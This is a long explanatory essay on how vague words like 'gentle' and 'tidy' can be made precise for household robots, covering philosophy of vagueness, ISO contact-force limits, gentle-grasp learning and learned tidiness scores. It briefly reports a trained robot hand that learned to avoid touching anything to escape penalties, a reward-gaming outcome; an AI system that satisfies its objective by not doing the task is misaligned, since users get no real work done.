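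Suppose the admissible limits for the glass run from 4 N to 8 N. Then "a 3 N touch is gentle" is true, "a 12 N touch is gentle" is false, and "a 6 N touch is gentle" is neither. The second premise of the sorites is false because every precisification has a last gentle force. But no individual step is false, because that force is 4 N on one precisification and 7.2 N on another. Oddly, this makes it true that a cut-off exists, even though no number can truly be called the cut-off.

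The corresponding design keeps several definitions and lets the robot act on its own only where they agree. The robot goes ahead below 4 N, refuses above 8 N, and asks the owner about anything in between. This suits "tidy" fairly well, because a robot could use one definition based on straight rows and another based on grouping by size, and look for an arrangement that satisfies both. The design's weakness is that it is hard to decide which definitions are admissible. The 4 and the 8 are thresholds too, and 4.00 is no easier to justify over 4.01 than 5.00 was over 5.01. Philosophers call this problem *higher-order vagueness*: it is unclear where the unclear cases begin. Fine has since become dissatisfied with the theory.

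*Degree theories* let a statement be partly true. Their best-known tool in engineering is the *fuzzy set*, from Zadeh's *Fuzzy Sets* (1965). An ordinary set either contains an object or does not, but a fuzzy set's membership function gives each object a grade from 0 to 1. For the set of numbers "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggests grades of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. "Not" subtracts a grade from 1, "and" takes the smaller of two grades, and "or" takes the larger.

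Suppose the grade of "gentle" for the glass falls in a straight line from 1 at 3 N to 0 at 9 N. Each extra 0.01 N then lowers it by 0.01/6, or about 0.0017. In one standard many-valued logic, due to Jan Łukasiewicz, an "if … then" statement falls short of full truth by however much less true its second half is than its first, so each of these steps is about 0.9983 true. People accept the second premise because it is almost true, but over 600 steps the small losses take the grade from 1 to 0. This is probably the most natural of the three explanations of why the argument is tempting.

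However, Zadeh's rule for "and" can give a contradiction a middling grade. Fine considers a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink and red" is plainly false because the two colours exclude each other, but if "pink" and "red" each have a grade of 0.5, the minimum rule gives the whole sentence 0.5 as well. In the same way, a 6 N touch would get 0.5 for "gentle", for "not gentle" and for "gentle and not gentle". An engineer who accidentally asked for a touch that was both would get no warning of the contradiction.

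### Where the numbers come from

With a fuzzy set, the robot can soften its movement steadily as the grade falls, instead of treating 4.99 N as fine and 5.01 N as a violation. But the engineer now has to choose an entire curve. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The exact grades, such as 0.5 rather than 0.45 for 6 N, seem just as arbitrary as a single threshold, and there are many more of them.

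Zadeh himself called such grades "precise, albeit subjective". He also brought back thresholds for deciding what belongs to the set. An object belongs if its grade reaches an upper level, does not belong if its grade is at or below a lower level, and is indeterminate in between. Assadi and Inverardi's curtain-opening robot needed a cut-off for the same reason.

Defenders of degrees can reply that the exact curve often doesn't matter. If two placements differ only in force, every curve that falls as force rises ranks them in the same order. But when placements differ in several dimensions, the exact curves can change the ranking. For example, whether 2 N with a 10 cm drag ranks above 5 N with no drag depends on the curves and on how the engineer combines them.

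A better reply is to base the grades on people's judgments. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* entry derives a smooth curve for "tall" from a threshold that varies, normally distributed around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A height's grade is the probability that it exceeds the threshold, so a man of 185 cm is tall to degree 0.84. An engineer could similarly ask 500 owners at what force a placement stops being gentle. If their answers were normally distributed around 5 N with a standard deviation of 1 N, a 4 N touch would have a grade of 0.84, because about 84% of owners would call it gentle.

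That number is an improvement because it has a source and a meaning, but the engineer still has to decide what share of owners is enough. The survey may also combine different problems. If the other 16% object because they own thinner glasses, those glasses need a separate limit, and averaging everyone's answers would hide this.

An engineer doesn't have to claim that any of these numbers is the true meaning of "gentle". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that someone who openly gives a vague word a precise sense for a special purpose doesn't have to defend the cut-off as the word's real meaning. People can judge the new definition by how simple and useful it is and how well it preserves the clear cases. By that standard, a 5 N limit that permits careful placements and rules out the ones that break glasses is far better than a 50 N limit, even though neither is "right".

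### Open texture and vehicles in the park

However good the curve for force is, it covers only the situations its designer had in mind. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that ordinary descriptive words have the same limit, which he called *open texture*. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) explains that however tightly people define an expression, there remain possible situations, perhaps remote ones, in which there is no right answer about whether it applies. Waismann's examples include a gigantic cat, a disappearing friend and radioactive gold, as Zeifert recounts in *Rethinking Hart*, and the spring-clip rack is a more everyday one. A word can therefore have open texture even if it has no borderline cases today.

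Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, made a related point about legal rules. A rule that bans vehicles from a public park plainly covers cars, which belong to the word's "core of settled meaning", but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in a "penumbra" where it is unclear whether the word applies. Hart added that human invention and natural processes keep producing new variants, and that somebody must take responsibility for classifying them because "logic is silent on how to classify particulars". Similarly, the formula G(done → Tidy(shelf)) doesn't determine which shelves count as tidy.

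Hart also described a bad way of handling such cases. A judge notes that an ordinary car runs on land, carries a person and propels itself, and then treats these features as the definition of "vehicle" everywhere. The judge therefore bans an electric toy car and allows bicycles, regardless of the rule's purpose. The engineer who defined a tidy shelf by upright glasses and straight rows made much the same mistake.

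Lon Fuller, who debated Hart, took him to mean that interpreting a rule is mostly a matter of finding what its individual words refer to. Fuller replied that nobody can apply even the core of a rule without knowing its purpose. He asked whether Hart's rule against vehicles in the park would keep out a working military truck that a group of patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. Schauer thinks another of Fuller's examples is better, because someone could argue that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle. In the other example, a station bans sleeping to stop people from living there, and a passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger is undeniably asleep, but applying the rule seems silly.

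A robot can face this problem even when it classifies everything correctly. Suppose the owner's child has filled six wine glasses to different heights to make a musical instrument for school and left them on the shelf. The shelf is untidy by the family's usual standard, but a robot that emptied the glasses and put them back in their row would ruin the project. The problem also arises with checked properties. The play corner has an exact boundary, but the robot still has to decide whether to cross it to pick up a knife that somebody has dropped by the mat.

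Schauer nonetheless defends the idea of a core. Fuller's truck is a good example only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule forbade it. And if words had meaning only in each particular use, people couldn't understand new sentences. Dropping a wine glass from a metre isn't gentle in any household, and a designer can rely on cases like that.

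### Would more data settle it?

Some engineers will see this as a practical problem. They can set a limit for each class of object, learn from owners' comparisons how to weigh force against sliding, add conditions about gaps and groups, and store separate settings for each household. Doctors have made similar progress on "obese". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index and, if she is still unsure, consult a weight-for-height chart. Each method settles some cases and leaves others open. For the wine glasses, the cases still open after enough work may be ones where the owner hardly minds what the robot does.

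The strongest reply is that data record decisions people have already made. A score learned from thousands of placements on flat shelves will still produce a number for the spring clip. That number will look like all the others, even though nobody has decided whether a 15 N push counts as gentle. More data can make such cases rarer but also harder to spot.

Others hold that the difficulty is one of principle. In *Open Texture*, Margalit summarizes Waismann's argument that no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because nobody can imagine them all. Ogleznev, a philosopher at Tomsk State University, says that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not this open texture.

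This argument seems correct, but it applies to nearly every word, including "stove". An engineer might hesitate over whether "the stove is on" describes an induction hob that has switched itself off but can still burn a hand, yet a program can check the stove rule without trouble on almost any day. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* also criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Some apparent gaps in meaning may just be ignorance. For example, a cracked glass either will or won't survive a 5 N grip, even if the robot can't find out which.

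The argument from principle rules out a complete definition of "gentle", but not a useful limit. The important difference between "gentle" and "stove" is probably how often puzzling cases turn up. A family might go years without seeing a stove that is hard to classify, but it brings home new objects all the time. A robot therefore needs to be able to notice unfamiliar cases and ask a person about them. Unfamiliarity is also a matter of degree, so the designer still has to choose a threshold for it, but a mistake there may only lead to an unnecessary question.

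### Deciding in advance or case by case

Lawyers have long compared two ways of making such decisions, rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while what a standard requires is decided only afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Rules usually take more work to make because somebody has to gather the information in advance, while standards usually take more work to apply because somebody has to gather it again for each case. The argument for a rule therefore gets stronger the more often similar cases arise.

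If making the rule costs *R* more than making the standard, and each use of the standard costs *s* more than each use of the rule, the rule becomes cheaper after *R*/*s* uses. Suppose it costs $20,000 to test common household objects and set force limits for them, and the robot touches or puts down such objects 2,000 times a day. If a remote technician would otherwise judge each contact for 25 cents, the limits pay for themselves after 80,000 contacts, or 40 days. If an AI model would judge each contact for a tenth of a cent, the limits pay for themselves after 20 million contacts, which would take one robot about 27 years but a fleet of 1,000 robots sharing the same limits ten days.

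These figures are invented and leave out the consequences of mistakes, but they suggest that a large fleet should have limits for the things it does constantly. The same reasoning favours judgement for rare cases, because it depends on the number of similar contacts. A robot that acts 2,000 times a day may encounter the spring-clip rack in only one house, so testing a special limit for that rack would never save as much effort as it took.

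Kaplow also separates when to decide from how much detail to include. A rule can set different limits for eggs, crates and thin-stemmed glasses, while a standard can be a single word. If a single 5 N limit is too crude to cover every object in the kitchen, that is a reason to write a more detailed rule, but not necessarily to leave the decision until later.

A court can apply a standard months after an accident and award damages. But a wine glass may break within a fraction of a second of touching the shelf, so the robot needs a limit already in place to protect it. Judging how gently the robot placed the glass afterwards can only improve later placements. The owner can judge tidiness an hour later, because the robot can still move the glasses if the owner dislikes the arrangement.

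## Gentle force: limits for touching people and measures for handling objects

Factories already use force limits of this kind for robots that touch people. These limits are based largely on volunteers' reports of when contact started to hurt. That method doesn't work for objects such as wine glasses, so researchers have proposed other measures of gentleness for handling them, and these can give conflicting results for the same grasp.

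### Limits for 29 regions of the body

The main international standard for installing industrial robots is ISO 10218-2. Its 2025 edition absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the documents and finds that the new edition keeps the specification's table of maximum forces and pressures for 29 regions of the body. The table is in an annex that is formally only guidance, but the binding text refers to it and requires whoever installs the robot to measure contact forces and pressures.

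Force and pressure need separate limits. A padded arm and a bolt head can both push with 50 N, but the bolt head concentrates that force on a much smaller patch of skin. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a critical review of these limits, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) note that the force values typically assume a contact area of no more than 1 cm². If the robot's surface spreads the load over 2 cm², the robot can move twice as fast for the same pressure. An arm that is acceptable with a rubber gripper can therefore be unacceptable when it holds a kitchen knife.

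The standard also distinguishes two kinds of contact:

- **Quasi-static contact**, or clamping, traps a body part so that it can't move away, as when a robot presses the owner's forearm against the worktop.
- **Transient contact** is a bump, after which the body part can recoil.

A transient contact lasts less than half a second. Its limits are at least twice the clamping limits because tissue tolerates a short load better than a sustained one. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, noted that the rules at the time allowed no impacts to the head or neck. The 2025 edition requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the face or head.

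By the time a robot has measured how hard it hit somebody, it is too late to slow down, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues derive the conversion from a simple model with two masses, the robot and the body part, and a spring between them that represents the flesh:

1. A robot with effective mass *m*<sub>R</sub> hits a body part with effective mass *m*<sub>H</sub> at speed *v*.
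2. The spring shortens until both masses move at the same speed. By then it has absorbed an energy of ½ × *m*<sub>R</sub>*m*<sub>H</sub>/(*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>) × *v*².
3. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* holds an energy of *F*²/2*k*.
4. Setting these energies equal, with *F* at its limit, gives the highest permissible speed: *v* = (*F*/√*k*) × √(1/*m*<sub>R</sub> + 1/*m*<sub>H</sub>).

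The specification gives the forearm an effective mass of 2 kg. With invented values of 4 kg for the robot, 40,000 N/m for stiffness and 150 N for the force limit, the robot may hit the forearm at up to 0.65 metres per second. If the forearm is already resting against a wall, it can't recoil, so it acts as if its mass were infinite, and the same force limit permits only 0.375 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues recommend this stricter calculation wherever the body part can't move. The specification itself accounts for clamping only through its lower force limits.

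### What the pain studies measured

In a project for DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 body sites of 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66. They recorded the lowest pressure each person found painful. Other values came from searches of published injury data, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. Under the specification, unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain or cause even a slight injury, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*.

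*Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) describes the existing limits as preliminary values from a literature survey that nobody had verified on volunteers. This seems too strong for the limits that came from Mainz, but the Mainz researchers only pressed slowly, so their study couldn't supply limits for impacts. Between 2015 and 2019, Fraunhofer IFF tested more than 100 people with a pendulum for impacts and a pressing device for clamping. The researchers concluded in their final report (DGUV, 2019) that they had enough data to set verified limits for both kinds of contact. The 2025 edition of the standard nevertheless kept the 2016 values.

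A pain limit also depends on whose pain threshold it uses. Researchers often choose the 75th percentile of volunteers' thresholds, which is the force at which three quarters of them have already reported pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that even this value was below the ISO limits, so a contact within the limits could still hurt most people a little. Volunteers reached the most pain they could bear at forces above the limits, and very few of those who went that far had even minor bruises. The limits therefore seem to prevent injury better than they prevent pain.

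The thresholds also depend on how researchers make contact. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports a trial with 37 adults that used two contact surfaces on two parts of the body. The results differed considerably from those of earlier studies, which used other contact conditions.

An engineer checks a real installation by making the robot hit or squeeze an instrument whose spring and damping material imitate the body part. In the two-mass model, peak force rises with the square root of stiffness, so an instrument with a spring a quarter as stiff as a real hand would show only half the real force.

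Behrens and Zimmermann report that the specification's stiffness values came from the same literature survey as its limits and were equally unverified. They warn that combining new limits with springs based on the old stiffness values would give incorrect results, so they derived new values from the Fraunhofer volunteers. They grouped similar body parts so that an instrument needs fewer springs. A body part could be up to 25% stiffer than its group's spring, which makes the reading about 11% too low in the two-mass model. Flesh also resisted less in slow pinching tests than in impacts, so a single spring can at best approximate both.

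### Outside the factory

These limits do not formally apply to the robot with the wine glasses or the carer's robot. ISO (2025) excludes household consumer products from the standard, along with service robots that the public can approach, medical uses and healthcare.

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, covers mobile servant robots and sets requirements for their design and for the information given to users. However, it came out two years before ISO/TS 15066, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the first document to define the body's limits for robotics. A designer of a home robot would therefore have to look outside ISO 13482 for a table of force limits by body region.

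The factory table would be a much better starting point than a guess. However, the Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, none older than 66. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) measured pain from collisions in 90 Korean men. Neither study included children, but a home robot may bump into a toddler or a frail grandmother.

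A robot could also stay within every limit and still be rough. DGUV classes strains at this level as unpleasant events, not injuries. Keeping contact to that level is a reasonable aim in a factory, where contact is usually accidental, but a carer touches people on purpose many times a day. If a robot gripped a man's arm just below his pain threshold whenever it helped him out of a chair, it would never hurt him, but he would hardly call it gentle. He would probably also care whether it tugged and whether it let go when he flinched.

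Zanella and colleagues ask whether safety should mean only preventing injury or also avoiding pain and discomfort. For a home robot, it seems best to treat the pain limit as an outer boundary and define gentleness separately within it. Zanella and colleagues also note that a robot could meet the standards just by staying switched off, and much the same problem arose in an experiment on gentle handling.

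### A robot hand that learned to touch nothing

Capping the torque of a robot's motors is the simplest way to limit its force, but it doesn't ensure gentle handling, because some tasks, such as hammering a nail or turning a lever, can briefly require high force (Huang, Zambelli and colleagues, 2019, *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The cap must allow that force, so the robot can use it throughout the rest of the movement too. Capping the total force or impact over a task requires knowing in advance the least amount the task needs.

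Huang and colleagues instead penalized sudden increases in force. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. If a fingertip sensor reads a force *f*(*t*) at time step *t*, the impact at that step is:

*m* = max(0, *f*(*t*+1) − *f*(*t*))

When a robot pushes a heavy object with 20 N, the push counts as a large impact if the force builds up in a fraction of a second, and as many small impacts if it takes several seconds. Steady or falling forces don't count.

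Any useful contact involves some increase in force, so small impacts should cost very little. Huang and colleagues multiplied each impact by a weight between 0 and 1 that follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. With their settings, the penalty is:

*m* / (1 + *e*<sup>−2(*m*−2)</sup>)

The 2 in front of the bracket controls how steeply the weight rises, and the 2 inside it is the impact, in newtons, at which the weight reaches one half.

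| Impact in one step | Weight | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 N | 0.047 | 0.024 |
| 1 N | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 2 N | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 3 N | 0.881 | 2.642 |
| 5 N | 0.998 | 4.988 |

Ideally, the weight would be the probability that an impact of that size damages the robot or the object. Huang and colleagues didn't have enough data on damage to estimate this, so they chose the curve themselves and suggested that a robot could learn it from experience.

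In a test of the penalty, a simulated five-fingered hand had to press a block with more than 5 N. When only success earned a reward, the hand learned the task quickly but struck the block hard. With the penalty added, it learned to avoid all contact, because it kept incurring penalties before it had ever succeeded. The STL rule "contact force is always at most 5 N" also favours a robot that never touches the glass.

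The solution was to train a separate model to predict the penalty for each action, and to give the hand a bonus when the prediction was poor. The bonus shrank as the penalty grew, so it encouraged exploration of light touches but not heavy blows. With this bonus, the hand learned to press the block gently, and it learned as quickly as it did without any penalty. A more general bonus, for movements whose results were hard to predict, led to interesting hand positions but little touching.

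In a harder version, the block "broke" if the impact exceeded 3 N. Breaking it ended the attempt and subtracted 0.5 points, while success added 5. A hand trained without the impact penalty broke the block a few times and then stopped touching it. The hand trained with both the impact penalty and the curiosity bonus learned fastest. A physical version of the hand also learned this task more consistently with both than with the alternatives.

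This is good evidence that a robot can learn to limit its impacts, but a fairly weak test of whether it can handle fragile things. The physical block was made of foam and counted as broken only because an impact reading had passed 3 N. The hand took 20 steps per second, so it could pass the test even if its force rose from 0 to 2.9 N and then to 5.1 N within a tenth of a second. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that impact is only one aspect of gentleness and that a robot could also minimize total force.

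### Just enough force to hold on

People usually grip an object only a little harder than they need to. *Learning Gentle Grasping from Human-Free Force Control Demonstration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this as its criterion for a gentle grasp. The grip force must stay above the minimum that prevents slipping, and typically exceeds it by no more than 60%.

The minimum force depends on weight and friction. A finger that presses with force *N* can hold up at most *μN*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction between the finger and the object. If two fingers share a weight *W*, each must press with at least *W*/(2*μ*). A 200 g wine glass weighs about 2 N. If *μ* is 0.5, each finger needs at least 2 N, and the gentle range is 2 to 3.2 N. If the glass is wet and *μ* falls to 0.25, the range becomes 4 to 6.4 N, so a 3 N grip that was gentle on the dry glass would let it slip.

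The criterion therefore sets a different limit for each object, and for the same glass on different days. This is a clear advantage over a fixed limit of 5 N. The 60% threshold is as open to the sorites argument as any other, but it is based on how people grip things.

A robot rarely knows the coefficient of friction. Estimating it by touch during a grasp can take more than 20 seconds. A simpler controller tightens the grip whenever it detects slipping, but by then the object is already moving. Li and colleagues measured the friction of a few household objects in advance and used it to generate suitable grips automatically. They then trained a small neural network to predict the right force from a touch sensor's readings.

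In 150 test grasps of five new objects, the robot dropped an object only once. Most of its final grips were at most 1.6 times the minimum force, or slightly more. Li and colleagues trained it only to lift things straight up, and objects that rotated in the grip were more likely to slip. A wine glass held off-centre could easily rotate. The method also failed on a frozen orange, which was too slippery, and on a soft plush toy.

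Li and colleagues write that a slightly excessive grip is harmless because real objects don't break at less than twice the minimum grip force. This is probably true of most things in a kitchen, but a thin plastic cup full of water can buckle at about the force needed to lift it. The criterion also covers only holding and lifting. The owner asked the robot to put the glasses back gently, and a robot that grips a glass with the right force can still bang it on the shelf.

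### "Gently" as a gripper setting

*Tabero*, the simulated robot whose grip changes with the adverb in its instruction, defines "gently" in yet another way. Its developers replayed recorded tasks with the gripper's stiffness and damping at their default settings, and labelled these runs "firmly" or "tightly". They then reduced both settings to 25% or 10% and labelled the new runs "gently" or "softly". Training on each version gave these results:

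| Setting for "gently" | Success when firm | Success when gentle | Average grip when firm | Average grip when gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of default | 0.87 | 0.79 | 31.3 N | 8.5 N |
| 10% of default | 0.86 | 0.52 | 32.4 N | 3.7 N |

So the same word corresponds to 8.5 N after one round of training and 3.7 N after the other. The lower setting also made the robot much less reliable, and the developers say slipping is likely at that level. The 10% version looks gentler if judged by average grip force alone, but by the slip criterion, a grip that lets a carton of milk fall is too weak.

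The same gripper setting can also produce different forces. The gripper acts like a closing spring, so it tends to squeeze a wide object harder than a narrow one. In the replayed recordings, the 25% setting produced an average of 24.0 N in one task, while the full setting produced an average of 22.6 N in another. "Gently" could therefore mean a firmer grip on one object than "firmly" did on another. Huang and colleagues' penalty and the slip criterion both avoid this problem by using measured forces.

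The developers say that touch is critical for adjusting the grip, because a version without touch input gripped at about 35 N whatever the adverb. But they had also trained that version on a gripper that could only open or close. Another version without touch input, trained to predict forces, averaged 30.4 N when told to be firm and 3.1 N when told to be gentle, though its low-level controller could still measure the contact force. Adding the best touch input raised success under gentle instructions from 45% to 52%. Touch seems to help, but most of the link between adverb and force probably came from training the model to predict forces.

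Their interpretation of the two unfamiliar adverbs is also doubtful. They write that the intermediate forces for "lightly" and "forcefully" match the words' meanings. But the 18.1 N for "forcefully" is almost exactly halfway between the trained gentle and firm grips, which is an odd place for it. The developers also tested two versions of the model with other kinds of touch input. The average grips, in newtons, were:

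| Touch input | "Gently", "softly" | "Lightly" | "Forcefully" | "Firmly", "tightly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of markers on the sensor | 3.7 | 14.5 | 18.1 | 32.4 |
| Measured forces | 3.3 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 28.5 |
| Images from the sensor | 3.6 | 10.6 | 11.8 | 30.6 |

All three versions gripped harder for "forcefully" than for "lightly", which suggests that they captured some of the difference in meaning. But the gap was only 1.2 to 3.6 N, compared with 25 to 29 N between the trained words. In two of the three versions, the force for "forcefully" was much closer to that for "gently" than to that for "firmly". The model seems to respond to an unfamiliar adverb with a medium grip, adjusted slightly in the right direction. The averages don't show whether it used medium force every time or gripped firmly in some runs and softly in others.

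### Two grasps of the same glass

*Tabero* measures gentleness by grip force, and Huang and colleagues measure it by impact. These measures can conflict. Suppose the same fingertip sensor records two grasps of a glass. In grasp A, the force rises to 8 N in sixteen steps of 0.5 N. In grasp B, it jumps to 3 N in a single step.

| | Grasp A | Grasp B |
|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty | 16 × 0.0237 ≈ 0.38 | 2.64 |
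| Grip force while holding the glass | 8 N | 3 N |

The penalty for B is about seven times A's, so A is gentler by the impact measure, but B is gentler by average grip force. The two measures concern different ways to damage a glass. A sudden tap might chip the rim, and a hard squeeze might crack the bowl.

Under the slip criterion, either A or B could be gentle, depending on how much force is needed to hold the glass. If each finger needs at least 2 N, B is within the gentle range of 2 to 3.2 N and A is far above it. If the glass is wet and full and each finger needs 6 N, the range is 6 to 9.6 N, so A is gentle and B drops the glass.

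The impact penalty is also very small for a slow squeeze. A robot that tightened its grip in steps of 0.5 N could reach almost 56 N before its total penalty matched the penalty for B's single jump, and many wine glasses would break well below that force.

The penalty also depends on how often the robot reads its sensor. At 20 readings per second, grasp A takes 0.8 seconds. At five readings per second, the same grasp would appear as four steps of 2 N, with a total penalty of 4.0. If B still appeared as a single jump, it would now be the gentler grasp by the impact measure too, although neither movement had changed. An engineer who copies the formula to a robot with a different sensor rate therefore has to choose the formula's settings again.

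Setting separate limits for impact and grip force avoids having to decide how much impact is equivalent to a newton of grip, as a single gentleness score would require. With limits of 1 N per step at 20 readings per second and 5 N overall, grasp A exceeds the total force limit and grasp B exceeds the impact limit, and the robot can look for a third grasp that meets both. The engineer still has to choose the two limits, but each has a physical meaning, and tests on real glasses can help set it.

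### Asking a model for a force in newtons

Testing every object in a home isn't practical, and the owner will keep buying new ones. The robot could instead send a photograph of the glass to a vision-language model and get back an estimate of a suitable maximum grip force in newtons. A program can then check the robot's grip force against that limit.

However, a photograph may not show that the glass is wet or has a hairline crack. Having the model estimate properties such as weight and friction may work better. A controller can use these estimates to calculate the minimum grip, and a touch sensor can correct them once the fingers make contact. If the friction estimate were wrong, the sensor would detect the glass starting to slip before the robot lifted it off the rack.

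Little evidence exists so far on how well models choose forces. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, asked three models from early 2025 to propose forces for physical tasks. For the same helpful tasks, the models' average magnitudes differed by more than a factor of two. Xie and colleagues recorded whether a model proposed a large enough force, not whether the force was right for the task. Today's models are much more capable and may well propose better forces, but a plausible number still needs to be tested on the object itself.

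A model that can generate helpful forceful actions can also generate harmful ones. Xie and colleagues found that adding safeguards reduced both. This is a serious drawback for care robots, because carers sometimes have to hold or press firmly. A limit on force can't remove the trade-off, since the same push may help one person and injure another.

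## Tidy arrangement as a learned score

Engineers who want to limit grip force can measure it in newtons, but tidiness has no unit. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to score how tidy a table is from a picture, and robots have used those scores to decide where to put things. Some aspects of a tidy shelf don't require a learned score, including most of those that matter for preventing injury.

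### The part of tidiness that a program can check

An untidy home can injure people in several ordinary ways, and an engineer can write a check for each:

| What could happen | What the program checks | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A glass falls off the shelf | The base of every glass is at least 3 cm from the edge | Positions of the glasses and the edge |
| A glass or a stack topples | It would survive a tilt of 10 degrees | Shapes and weights |
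| Somebody cuts a hand | Every blade is in a block, a sheath or a closed drawer | Which objects have blades |
| Somebody trips | Nothing lies on a 90 cm wide path between the doors | A floor plan |

The figures of 3 cm, 10 degrees and 90 cm are also choices, but they are easier to defend than a limit on crooked rows because physics and accident records can inform them. For example, a wine glass with a base 7 cm across and its centre of mass 12 cm up falls over when tilted more than about 16 degrees, while a tumbler with the same base and its centre of mass 4 cm up can tilt about 41 degrees before it falls.

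*TidyFlow* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also separates physical validity from tidiness. Its system proposes layouts for objects on a table, and a program rejects any layout in which two objects overlap or one sticks out over the edge, then scores the rest for tidiness. For everyday objects, 95% of layouts from an older method, SceneScore, passed the check, compared with 89% of TidyFlow's. But SceneScore's average tidiness score was 0.40, compared with 0.72 for TidyFlow. So a layout can be free of collisions and still be untidy, at least by the team's own score.

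Those two checks mainly ensure that the objects fit on the table. An unsafe layout can still pass, such as one with a wine glass whose base is flush with the edge. The tidiness score may not penalize that layout either. One part of the score rewards layouts centred on the table, but it uses the average position of all the objects, so two identical glasses at opposite edges get full marks on that part. An engineer who is worried about falling glasses has to add the 3 cm margin separately.

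*My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) treats the distance between fragile glasses and the shelf edge as a personal preference, since glasses further back are harder to reach. People do differ on this, but a robot that learned the distance from a careless household would leave glasses where a child could knock them off. It seems better to set fixed hazard checks first and let the robot learn preferences only among the arrangements that pass.

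The remaining questions are whether the shelf looks orderly and whether the things on it belong together.

### Where the pencil goes

*Tidy Up the Table* (Xu and Hsu, 2023) surveyed people about what makes a table tidy. Over 90% prioritized grouping objects of similar type and function, with visual neatness second. The paper therefore splits tidiness into *semantic* tidiness, or how well objects are grouped, and *visual-spatial* tidiness, or how orderly the layout looks. The two can conflict. For example, a pencil goes with a notebook because people use them together, but it looks more like a fork, so it would go with the cutlery in a layout based on visual symmetry.

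The system handles the two parts separately. GPT-4 receives a list of the objects and proposes moves such as "place this near that", without coordinates. A program then samples positions that avoid collisions, and a neural network compares pictures of the results to find the tidiest arrangement.

To train the network, Xu and Hsu needed many pictures at different levels of tidiness. They started from tidy tables and repeatedly moved a random object to a random place, assuming that each picture was tidier than the ones after it. They also shifted single objects slightly to get pairs with small differences. They took more comparisons from early in each sequence and spaced the later ones further apart, because one random move visibly spoils a tidy table but hardly changes a messy one.

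The network learns a score *r* for each picture. The probability that picture A is tidier than picture B is then:

*e*<sup>*r*(A)</sup> / (*e*<sup>*r*(A)</sup> + *e*<sup>*r*(B)</sup>)

Training adjusts the scores so that this probability is high whenever A came earlier in the sequence. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so it is 0.73 whether A and B score 2 and 1 or 12 and 11. The scores can therefore rank two shelves, but no particular value means "tidy enough".

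Thirty people then looked at the results for 70 messy tables with familiar types of object. They said whether each final layout was tidy in each of the two senses:

| Method | Semantic tidiness | Visual-spatial tidiness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 chooses exact positions | at most 32% | at most 32% |
| GPT-4 groups, a program avoids collisions | 78.2% | 30.1% |
| GPT-4 groups, the learned score chooses positions | over 90% | over 90% |

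The first row no longer reflects what language models can do, but the other two are still worth comparing. Both methods used the same groupings, yet people found the groups more sensible when the layout was neat. Xu and Hsu explain that a messy layout makes a reasonable grouping hard to see. So the two kinds of tidiness are less separate than the survey suggested.

The network gets only an overhead view of the table, and Xu and Hsu leave physical stability to future work. A stack of similar objects looks like a single object from above, and they note that their model can come to favour stacking because it hides objects from view. Stacking works well for tuna cans, but the toppling check would be needed to stop a robot from stacking wine glasses.

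### Learning from 413 templates

Kee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Tidiness Score-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Visual Tabletop Rearrangement*, let a learned score direct the whole job. Their system, TSMCTS, uses no language model and receives no target layout. They built its score in four steps:

1. They arranged objects by hand in a simulator and recorded each tidy arrangement as a *template*, a set of spatial relations such as "fork left of plate, knife right of plate". The ten relations are on, under, left, right, front, behind and the four diagonals. This gave 413 templates for coffee tables, dining tables, office desks and bathrooms, with up to 16 for the same set of objects.
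2. A program turned the templates into tidy scenes by varying distances, swapping similar objects and shifting the whole arrangement. It then untidied each scene by moving random objects to random positions, one at a time.
3. Played backwards, each sequence runs from messy to tidy. Scene number *t* in a sequence of *T* scenes gets the score (*t* − 1)/(*T* − 1), so the five scenes in a sequence score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
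4. A network learned to predict these scores from overhead pictures, using 162,000 of the 224,225 scenes. A second network learned from the same data which moves to suggest.

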